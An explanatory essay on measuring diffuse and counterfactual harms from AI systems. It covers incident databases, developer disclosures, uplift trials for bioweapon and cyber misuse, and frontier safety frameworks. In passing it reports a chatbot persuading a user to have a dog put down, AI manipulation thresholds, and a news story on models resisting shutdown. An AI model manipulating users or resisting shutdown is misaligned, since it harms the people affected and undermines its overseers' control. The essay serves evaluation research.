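# Measuring diffuse and counterfactual harms in AI misuse evaluations

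## Harms that leave no incident, and the comparison needed to see them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, outside researchers and regulators try to measure the harm those systems do. They count incidents, meaning harmful events with a time, a place and an identifiable victim, such as a fraud committed with a cloned voice. They also run misuse evaluations, which test whether, and how much, an AI system helps people do harm, and societal-impact evaluations, which study a system's effects on its users, other people or institutions.

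Some harms leave no incident to count. An employer's screening software ranks an applicant just below the cut-off, and she never learns that a human recruiter would have offered her the job. A journalist who has seen colleagues receive AI-generated sexual images of themselves decides not to write about the people who make them. A politician dismisses a genuine recording as a fake, and enough voters believe the denial for the recording to make no difference. Incident databases built from news reports are unlikely to record these harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

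### Diffuse harms and counterfactual harms

Discussions of these cases often conflate diffuse harms with counterfactual ones. A diffuse harm is spread thinly across many people or over a long time, so no single event shows it. A harm is counterfactual when it consists of something not happening.

A harm can be diffuse or counterfactual without being both. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each suffer a moderate headache. That harm is diffuse, but the headaches all occur and a survey could count them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, describes the opposite case, in which software that reads brain scans overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies without surgery. There is one identifiable victim, whose family may sue. But the harm lies in an operation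 that did not take place, and the hospital's records show only a death from brain cancer.

Measuring diffuse harm requires large samples, but even a large sample of records from the actual world is not enough to measure counterfactual harm. That requires a comparison with a world in which the missing thing happened. The harm from the unwritten article becomes both diffuse and counterfactual once many journalists make the same choice, and most of the harms in the later sections are also both.

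### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians formalise the comparison by giving each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to them with the AI system, and Y(0) is what happens without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the system harms them if Y(1) is worse than Y(0). For the job applicant, let 1 stand for an offer and 0 for none. If the recruiter would have made her an offer but the software rejected her, then Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 and the effect is −1.

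Nobody can observe both numbers. The applicant went through the software, so her Y(0) would remain unknown even if the employer published every file it had. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a user who abandons a product after a redesign. The company can never learn whether that user would have stayed with the old version. Researchers therefore choose a baseline to stand in for the situation they can't observe. It might be a search engine, an older model or the period before release. Misuse evaluations already use a baseline when they report uplift, the increase in a user's ability to do something harmful compared with that baseline.

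A randomised trial is the most reliable way to build this comparison. It randomly assigns people to use the system or go without it. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways no one recorded, so the average outcome in the group without the system can stand in for what the other group would have experienced without it. The trial estimates the average effect across the group but can't show the effect on each person.

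Without randomisation, the usual problem is confounding, a misleading association produced by something that affects both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Comparing users and non-users of the same age, income and health reduces confounding, but removes it only if the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both chatbot use and loneliness, which researchers cannot confirm from the data.

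Two more measures recur throughout the literature: prevalence and the attributable fraction. Prevalence is the share of a population, or of a set of conversations, that has some feature at a given time. For example, 3% of a chatbot's users might show signs of distress in a given week. To account for how many of them would have been distressed anyway, epidemiologists use the attributable fraction.

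A standard deviation effect expresses a change as a share of the ordinary spread of answers or outcomes among people. If readers rate their trust in news on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of their ratings (roughly the typical distance from the average) is 20 points, a fall of 2 points is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That would move a reader from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile, a change nobody would notice in one person. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a diffuse effect, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

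### Harm as a shortfall that gains cannot offset

An average effect nets losses against gains. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a definition that keeps them apart. It starts from a default action, which plays the part of the baseline. For each person, take how well off they would have been under the default and subtract how well off they actually are. If the answer is negative, because the person gained, replace it with zero. Then average over everything that might have happened under the default, given what is known about the person:

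expected harm = average of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

Expected benefit is defined the same way, but it counts gains over the default instead of shortfalls. Richens and colleagues prove in their first theorem that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary average effect. This definition of "counterfactual harm" is broader than the everyday sense used above because it covers any shortfall against the default, including headaches.

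An example adapted from the medical one in their paper shows the use of the definition. Of 100 people, 50 would do well without any AI system. System A helps 30 of the others and hurts nobody. System B helps 40 and hurts 10.

| | Well either way | Helped | Hurt | Badly off either way | Doing well with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| System B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

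A trial of either system would show 50 people in 100 doing well without it and 80 doing well with it. The average effect is 30 in 100 for both, but A helps 30 people and harms none, while B helps 40 and harms 10. A larger trial could not tell them apart, because that requires knowing how each person would do both with and without the system, and a trial records only one of those outcomes per person.

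### What a trial can still establish

The averages do limit how many people the system can hurt. Anyone it hurts must be both among the 50 who would do well without it and among the 20 who do badly with it, so it hurts at most 20 people in 100. The minimum is zero, since more people do well with the system than without it. Systems A and B both fall within that range.

Kallus proves that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow, and that background information about people narrows them. Suppose the 100 people are 50 experienced workers and 50 novices, with results reported separately for each group. Among the experienced workers, 40 do well without the system and 30 with it. Among the novices, 10 do well without it and all 50 with it. The totals are still 50 and 80. The system must have hurt at least 10 of the experienced workers, and it cannot have hurt any novice, because every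 novice does well with it. The possible number of people hurt narrows from 0–20 to 10–20, which rules out a system like A.

A developer that releases features to randomly chosen users, as many technology companies do, could run this analysis on data it already holds, but it will often lack data on the outcome. Its logs record whether someone came back the next day, but seldom whether they got the job. Kallus also warns that a null result does not rule out harm. If half of users click under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made everyone who used to click stop and everyone else start.

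Stronger assumptions allow more precise estimates of counterfactual harm. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and makes the expert choose from it. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone goes wrong with the shortlist. If cutting wrong answers from a list never turns an expert's correct choice into a mistake, harm occurs exactly when the expert is right unaided and the software has left the right answer off the list. Researchers can count those cases from experts working alone, before anyone deploys the software. However, no experiment can check that assumption. A weaker one, about average success rates, is testable but gives only a range for the amount of harm. Using human predictions from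 two earlier studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

### Disputes over the default

All of these figures depend on the default, and Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever asks the question. A doctor who withholds a standard treatment harms the patient, because the natural comparison is with giving it, while a passing stranger who does nothing only fails to help. Whether the software harmed the job applicant could depend on whether the default is a decision by a human recruiter or by a fair procedure.

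Beckers, Chockler and Halpern offer a rival, causal account. They replace the default action with a default level of well-being, which may vary with what a person is entitled to expect. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their notion of cause is designed for cases of pre-emption, where a second threat would have done the same damage a moment later. In one example, a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. Comparing only the outcomes would show no harm from the heart attack, because he would have died anyway. The same problem arises in misuse when a criminal uses a chatbot for something that a search engine would also have supplied. The chatbot adds nothing compared with the search engine, but it did play a part in the crime. Richens and colleagues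 can also reach the causal account's verdict in such cases by limiting the comparison to chosen causal routes.

The two accounts disagree about the medical treatments behind systems A and B. Richens and colleagues score them at 0% and 10% of patients harmed, while Beckers and colleagues, in *Quantifying Harm*, score them at 16% and 20%. Under each treatment, 20 in 100 patients die. Treatment B kills its 20 directly, including 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway, and the causal account counts all 20 as harmed by B. Treatment A kills no one, but B would have cured 80% of the 20 who die under A, so those 16 count as harmed by A. This calculation assumes that responses to the two treatments are independent and that a cure is the outcome patients can expect.

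Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call a drug in A's position less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Both sides have a point, but the Richens definition is easier to use for measurement because it needs only one declared baseline, while the causal account needs a model of every alternative.

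A more recent objection matters more in practice. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs three hypothetical options for tuberculosis patients and compares them in pairs by the share of people who end up worse off. By this measure, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would fare better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Similarly, a developer that tests each new model only against the previous one could accept a series of changes that each look acceptable but together leave people worse off than at the start, which is a reason to keep one fixed baseline as well.

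Sawant and Stensrud favour comparing only average well-being, which a trial can estimate and which always produces a consistent ranking. But this comparison again fails to distinguish A from B. They object to head counts partly because these ignore how much each person loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by defining a harm rate, the proportion of people worse off, separately from a harm value, the expected loss. Diffuse harms typically combine a high rate with a low value, so reporting either number alone would mislead.

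### From one person to a population

To get from an effect per person to a total, the simplest method is a product:

total effect = people reached × share exposed × average effect per exposed person

Suppose a service has 10 million users, 2% of whom encounter AI-generated abuse in a given month, and a trial finds that such an encounter raises the chance that someone stops posting by half a percentage point. Then 200,000 people are exposed and 1,000 of them stop posting because of the abuse, but no incident database would list them. The number of users usually comes from company records, the exposure rate from a survey or a sample of conversations, and the effect from a trial.

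Keeping the factors separate also guards against a common misreading of incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a rising count may reflect more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use, and each calls for a different response. However, multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each factor in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true total could be anywhere from 125 to 8,000. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate for a quantity when experts' plausible range for it spans more than a factor of 100.

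The product can hide harm when effects are uneven. For system B it gives a net gain of 30 people in 100, which conceals the 10 people the system hurts. It is also too low when the people most exposed are the most vulnerable, because the average effect was measured in ordinary volunteers. Finally, it does not show whether the harm is concentrated in one group. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would judge the policy far more severely if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if they had been picked by chance.

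Both the trial and the product assume that one person's exposure does not affect anyone else's outcome, so they fail in a different way when it affects people who were never exposed. If an AI-written application gets one candidate an interview that another would have had, a trial that compares the two shows a benefit, even though the number of interviews stays the same. Economists who study hiring have long had to design their studies around this problem. The disbelieved recording raises it too, because voters who have never seen a fake may have heard enough about fakes to doubt a real recording.

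## What incident databases and developers' release reports count

A harm usually enters the AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, because a journalist wrote about it and somebody submitted the story. The database merges all coverage of one event into a single entry (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, TIME, 2026). Human editors check that AI played a large enough part in the harm. They recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

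For a harm to enter the database, someone has to notice it and connect it to AI, a reporter has to find it newsworthy, and a reader has to submit the article. Some cases are lost at each step, and the job applicant rejected by screening software is lost at the first. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that some of those never reach the database.

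Automated collection finds more incidents but still misses those that never reach the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that collects incidents from news in many languages. It logged 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

### What 499 incidents contain

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake.

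The way the repositories define an incident may partly explain that second finding. Both define it as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the repositories are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up over time. They add that several of these harms, including lost critical thinking, addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users.

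Under the coding rules, a possible harm from a dated event could also enter the dataset more easily than an actual harm that built up gradually. Where a report did not establish that anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. They deliberately did not speculate about cumulative effects.

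Some diffuse harms enter incident databases when they produce an event. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online portals. The extra work had been spread over many editors, but reporters could write about the closures. Li and colleagues added a category for such cases, "overburdening ecosystems".

### What an empty category means

A larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Each incident could receive one code for harm to an individual and one for harm to a population or institution. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The codes for societal destabilisation, productivity loss and erosion of trust in public information had no cases.

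It is tempting to conclude that AI is not doing these things to children, or at least not often. The data support a much narrower claim. By a standard rule of thumb, finding zero cases in a random sample of 1,331 puts an upper limit of about 3/1,331, or 0.23%, on how common such cases are among incidents of the kind sampled. That is a limit on the share of reported incidents that coders would label this way. To say anything about the amount of harm, one also needs the chance that a harm becomes a recorded incident. If N harms occur and each has a small, independent chance d of entering the record, then

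probability of an empty category ≈ e^(−N × d)

Suppose 100,000 people suffer some slow harm. If one case in a thousand were recorded as an incident, the database would hold about 100 of them, and an empty category would be almost impossible. If one in a million were, the category would be empty about 90% of the time. For a harm that nobody can notice, the recorded fraction, d, is zero, so an empty category carries no information about how many people were harmed.

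Some of the zeros in this study can be explained by how incidents were coded or selected. "Anxiety / distress" had no cases, but "emotional distress" had 36, so the coders evidently preferred one of two overlapping labels. They could also assign only one population-level code to each incident. If fake nude images of a pupil spread through a school, they could record the circulation of toxic content but not a loss of trust as well. Every incident had to involve a minor, so few were likely to involve lost productivity at work. The energy consumption code also had no cases, although AI data centres consume energy.

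Jiao and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates of harm, and say that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. An empty category is evidence that a harm is absent only if the method would probably have detected it. News-based records are fairly likely to capture a child's death or an armed police response to a false alarm, but not a gradual loss of trust, which repeated surveys would measure better.

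### Laws that count one incident at a time

Mandatory reporting could reveal harms that journalists miss, but the new laws also focus on events. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that neither law adds up many small harms.

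As they describe SB 53, an incident meets its thresholds if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The bill refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining several. A fault that caused 20 million people $100 of damage each would cost $2 billion in total, but on this reading it would not qualify if each loss counted as a separate incident.

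The passages of the EU definition that Gomez and colleagues quote include "serious harm to a person's health" and "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The rights clause looks more promising for diffuse harm, since it might cover hiring software that discriminates slightly against many applicants. But to use it, someone would first have to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and identify signs of infringement that a developer can observe. The Act also acknowledges effects that spread "at scale across the value chain", but Gomez and colleagues find no working procedure for detecting a pattern across incidents.

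The researchers then tested their own eight-criterion escalation scheme on ten incidents. Two cases, psychological harm to chatbot users and sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, triggered escalation only after the researchers grouped many minor events by common cause. Escalation on severity required level 4 out of 5. The paper lists both cases as escalated but also reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category when scored against numerical descriptions, which makes the result shakier. The test covered only ten cases, scored by the scheme's own designers, so it can show where such rules fail but not how often they do.

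The proposed remedy comes from finance, where EU rules already require firms to combine related IT incidents that share a root cause. Developers would agree on categories of harm, monitor each one continuously, and report when its rate rose beyond a set tolerance. This would suit developers, who can see their own conversation logs. However, it would miss a harm that has stayed steady since release, because it detects only changes in the rate. To catch such a harm, the tolerance would have to be set against a baseline from before the product existed, which company logs cannot provide.

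### What developers publish at release

Developers also publish evaluations when they release a model. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 of these release reports and 248 sources published after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored each document from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 meant nothing was reported, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

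The table gives averages for the release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures and the number of models released in each quarter.

| Topic | All 186 reports | 2022 (17 reports) | January–September 2025 (47 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and representational harm | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
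| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

No topic's average score over the whole period reaches the level for a vague mention. The fall in environmental reporting is the most informative, because developers had shown that they could report on this topic. Part of the decline could come from new companies entering the sample, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies, including Meta, reported less over time.

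Ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers suggest why. One said such evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because the subject has become touchy. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because offensive output embarrasses the company. Interviewees said they lacked a good method for some other topics.

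Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, against 0.77 for developers' own reporting. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a release report scores zero for each topic it omits, whereas the researchers found third-party studies by searching for work on each topic and would seldom have included one that ignored it. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but only the developer can report how many people labelled its training data and on what terms.

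The seven topics also leave out most diffuse harm, because Reuel and colleagues studied properties of the model and its production and excluded effects on people and society, such as trust and inequality. A perfect score of 3 on every topic would therefore not show whether anyone had stopped posting, lost a job or stopped believing true reports.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, comes closer to those effects in a later review, its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers what 13 developers disclosed after release. It found that the public had more information than ever on how people use AI and on its possible effects on jobs, but that the prevalence of harms, serious incidents and broader societal impacts remained unknown. Developers reported child sexual abuse material, but not how common other misuse was.

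An evaluation labelled "third party" may not be independent of the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published with their most advanced models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped assess.

### Many warnings, few measurements

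Academic research had a similar gap. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Just over a third warned that it would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact.

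Those nine used one-off surveys or experiments to measure whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether exposure affected memory. The first two measures have weak construct validity, meaning that they may not capture what they are supposed to measure. Readers may be no worse informed for failing to identify a machine-written article, and they may come to doubt genuine reports even if they spot every fake.

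Better measurement would take more than a larger experiment. Lai and colleagues examine the fear that fabricated academic papers will erode knowledge. To test it, a researcher would need the rate at which journals rejected or retracted unreliable papers before generative AI, and a separate record of public trust in science over the same years. Databases of retractions exist, but only editors and reviewers know about most rejections. The researcher would also need a reliable way to detect AI-written papers and a way to rule out other causes of a fall in trust.

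### The case for incident records, and an attempt to widen them

Incident records are still useful, because a single well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, however biased the collection. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a "nudification" app in 2023 to make fake nude images of female classmates, who had never used the app. Jiao and colleagues use the case to show that safeguards aimed at the user cannot protect such victims. Incident records are also quick to compile and often name a company that can be asked to explain itself, although Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

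Researchers can catch more harms by dropping the requirement for a news story. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. About 8,500 concerned grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired the model. No single post would count as an incident, but the surge was visible within days.

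In a check of 100 posts, half selected by the filter and half rejected, only 70% of the selected posts really described an AI harm. At that rate, the total would include roughly 400,000 genuine posts. The filter's reported recall, the share of genuine posts it catches, was 97%, which implies that it missed one genuine post among the 50 rejected. But the filter rejected a much larger share of the full dataset than of this sample. If it missed genuine posts at the same rate among the roughly five million left out, it would have missed about 100,000, and recall would be nearer 80%. Both recall figures are very uncertain because they depend on a single missed post.

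The word "harm" also overstates much of the material. The model tagged 45% of posts as user frustration, often about routine faults, although a post could carry several tags. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of posts described harm to the person posting, and posts about environmental damage or concentrated power were rare. The upward trend may also be partly an artefact of how the communities were selected. The researchers chose those where AI harms were most prominent in May and June 2026, then looked back to January 2025. Communities chosen for a high level at the end of a period will tend to show a rise over that period.

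Rowe and colleagues suggest applying the same method to support tickets and customer feedback. A developer could then divide complaints by its number of active users, which Reddit data do not allow, and compare the rate before and after a product change. But the complaints would come only from people who knew something had gone wrong and chose to report it. Like the Reddit data, they would leave out people who gave up posting or never learned why an application failed.

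## Uplift trials: the comparison misuse evaluations already make

Developers measure one counterfactual before they release a model. An uplift trial compares how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model. Most published trials concern biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### How a trial works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps novices plan something dangerous. It recruits 50 people with basic scientific training and gives the model to half of them, chosen at random. The other half, the control arm, use a search engine and other ordinary tools. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Experts then mark each plan out of 100 without knowing which group it came from.

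Suppose the control group averages 40 points and the model group averages 50, an estimated uplift of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. With 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1 to 21 points. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result "not significant". But it also includes an uplift of 20 points, which would raise the control group's average by half, so the trial is too small to tell a harmless model from a worrying one.

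Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift should be a core safety metric. This position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The paper's main measure is a ratio:

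uplift ratio = average performance with the model ÷ average performance without it

In the example, the ratio is 1.25. If nobody in the control group can do the task, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.

The ratio is easy to read but depends heavily on how well the control group does. A 10-point gain gives a ratio of 3 if the control group averages 5 points, but only 1.2 if it averages 50. The paper gives 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should cause concern, but on a 100-point scale the ratio cannot reach 5 if the control group averages more than 20. Developers should therefore also publish the raw scores and intervals, as the paper recommends.

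### What the published trials found

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, of which four report no sample size and only one has public data. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 24 people worked on a task related to obtaining a dangerous virus, eight in each of three conditions. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant. A trial this small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a large one.

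Another 2025 trial, on planning how to acquire biological weapons, found a statistically significant ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.5) were not significant. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants, so outsiders can't judge how precise these figures are.

The ratios also vary between trials of the same model. Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 2.1 in an earlier trial on the same kind of task and 1.32 on a different biological task, where Opus 4's was 1.82. The ratio depends on the task and the participants as well as the model, so it is hard to use as a fixed threshold.

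To reduce the risk of missing a real danger, the paper recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, instead of the usual 80%. For an effect of half a standard deviation, that raises the required group size from about 63 people to about 105. A developer that wants to claim safety should also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a limit set in advance. The 50-person trial would fail this test for any limit of 10 points or less.

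Even a large trial has a construct validity problem, because participants can't build a weapon and must do a safer task instead. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well results on safe tasks predict results on similar tasks. Their standard is undemanding and not entirely consistent. In the main text, results on the safe task must explain over 25% of the variation in results on the other task, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. Because a trial can take months, they also suggest predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, but this would need far more trials than the nine they found.

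Developers sometimes act before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic explained in a May 2025 report that it had decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next model before establishing that they were necessary. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Acting early is a better rule than treating a non-significant result as reassurance, because a small trial can rule out so little.

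### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Uplift is only part of the evidence about misuse. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it does so, including in comparison with other tools. Observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

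In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens with pandemic potential. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the exercise had not tested whether the students would have performed as well with Google. Later studies that did measure uplift gave what Goldstein and Sastry call a "messier picture".

Good performance does not guarantee use, either. US analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. To catch such errors, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what people use a system for, who they are and how often they use it. A developer can get some of this from its own conversation logs, but not when others run the model on their own machines. The logs also under-represent people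 who are good at hiding.

Each stage can give false reassurance in a different way. At the plausibility stage, testers may fail to find a prompt or tool that would have unlocked the capability. A performance trial uses volunteers in place of criminals. Monitoring can't show what misusers would do with a model they can't yet access. Evidence from all three stages is therefore more convincing than a strong result from one.

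### Choosing the baseline

The control arm in an uplift trial usually has a search engine, but the developer could give it the previous model instead. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with ordinary tools, and each of ten successive models raises that share by 3 percentage points. A developer that compares each model with the one before it, and treats gains under 5 points as minor, will approve all ten. By then the share has reached 50%, a gain of 30 points and an uplift ratio of 2.5, although no single step had a ratio above 1.15.

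The small steps are also much harder to detect. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 2,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 20% from 23%, but only about 40 to distinguish 20% from 50%. A developer that compared each new model with the previous one in trials of ordinary size could easily find no significant difference ten times in a row.

The best baseline depends on the decision:

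| Decision | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Does the new version need stronger safeguards than the current one? | The current version |
| Do the safeguards work? | The same model without them |
| Would releasing this model add to the danger today? | Everything else a misuser could use today, including rival models |
| How much has AI as a whole added to the danger? | The tools available before generative AI |

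Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that sets the levels of capability that call for extra safeguards. Each framework includes at least one fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons.

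Fixed baselines prevent gradual drift but become harder to recreate over time. A control group in 2026 can't search the web as it was in 2021, and many participants will have learned things from chatbots. If the search engine shows AI-written answers, even a "search only" group is using AI. These differences make the measured uplift smaller than the uplift over a true 2021 baseline.

Comparison with existing alternatives became prominent in the 2024 debate over open models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. Opponents of open release pointed to the dangerous things such models could produce. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines or closed models. Goldstein and Sastry cite them for the point that bad actors are unlikely to choose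 a system that offers no advantage over their other tools.

This works for a single release, but the marginal risks of several releases do not add up to their joint effect. Suppose three developers release equally capable models in the same month. Each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because misusers would switch to the other two. But withdrawing all three would make a difference. This is the same problem as with the heart attack and the cannonball.

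Companies could use this argument to lower their standards under the current frameworks. Google notes that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But it must acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent a slow decline, since each company could settle for being slightly more careful than the least careful one.

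In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

### What the safety frameworks cover

The frameworks also determine which harms get an evaluation that can affect a model's release. The table compares the versions in force, which date from July 2026 for Anthropic, April 2026 for Google and April 2025 for OpenAI. OpenAI also has a newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

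| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems"; no general figure | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; the newer document includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | "Severe scale"; no figure |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold in the main policy; a separate compliance document covers it | Left out of the main framework; the newer document relies mainly on monitoring after release | An exploratory threshold |
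| Wider societal harm | Usage policy and societal-impact research | Other safety work | Other responsibility practices |

A diffuse harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's main definition. If 300 million people each lost $1,000, the total would be $300 billion. But OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets four other conditions. The capability must have a plausible route to the harm, and a test must be able to closely track the potential for that harm. The outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual harm that society could still remedy fails the last condition, however large it is.

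OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria and, in the company's view, many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that a societal response is needed but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk. The objection is convincing, since OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks that do not yet meet its criteria. The 2026 document covers manipulation again, but without the risk tiers that OpenAI set for cyberattacks and weapons.

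Google goes further on manipulation. Its threshold concerns a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company has developed new evaluations with human participants. But Google also doesn't recommend costlier security, partly because such harm happens more slowly. That makes sense if society uses the extra time to respond, which requires someone to notice the harm.

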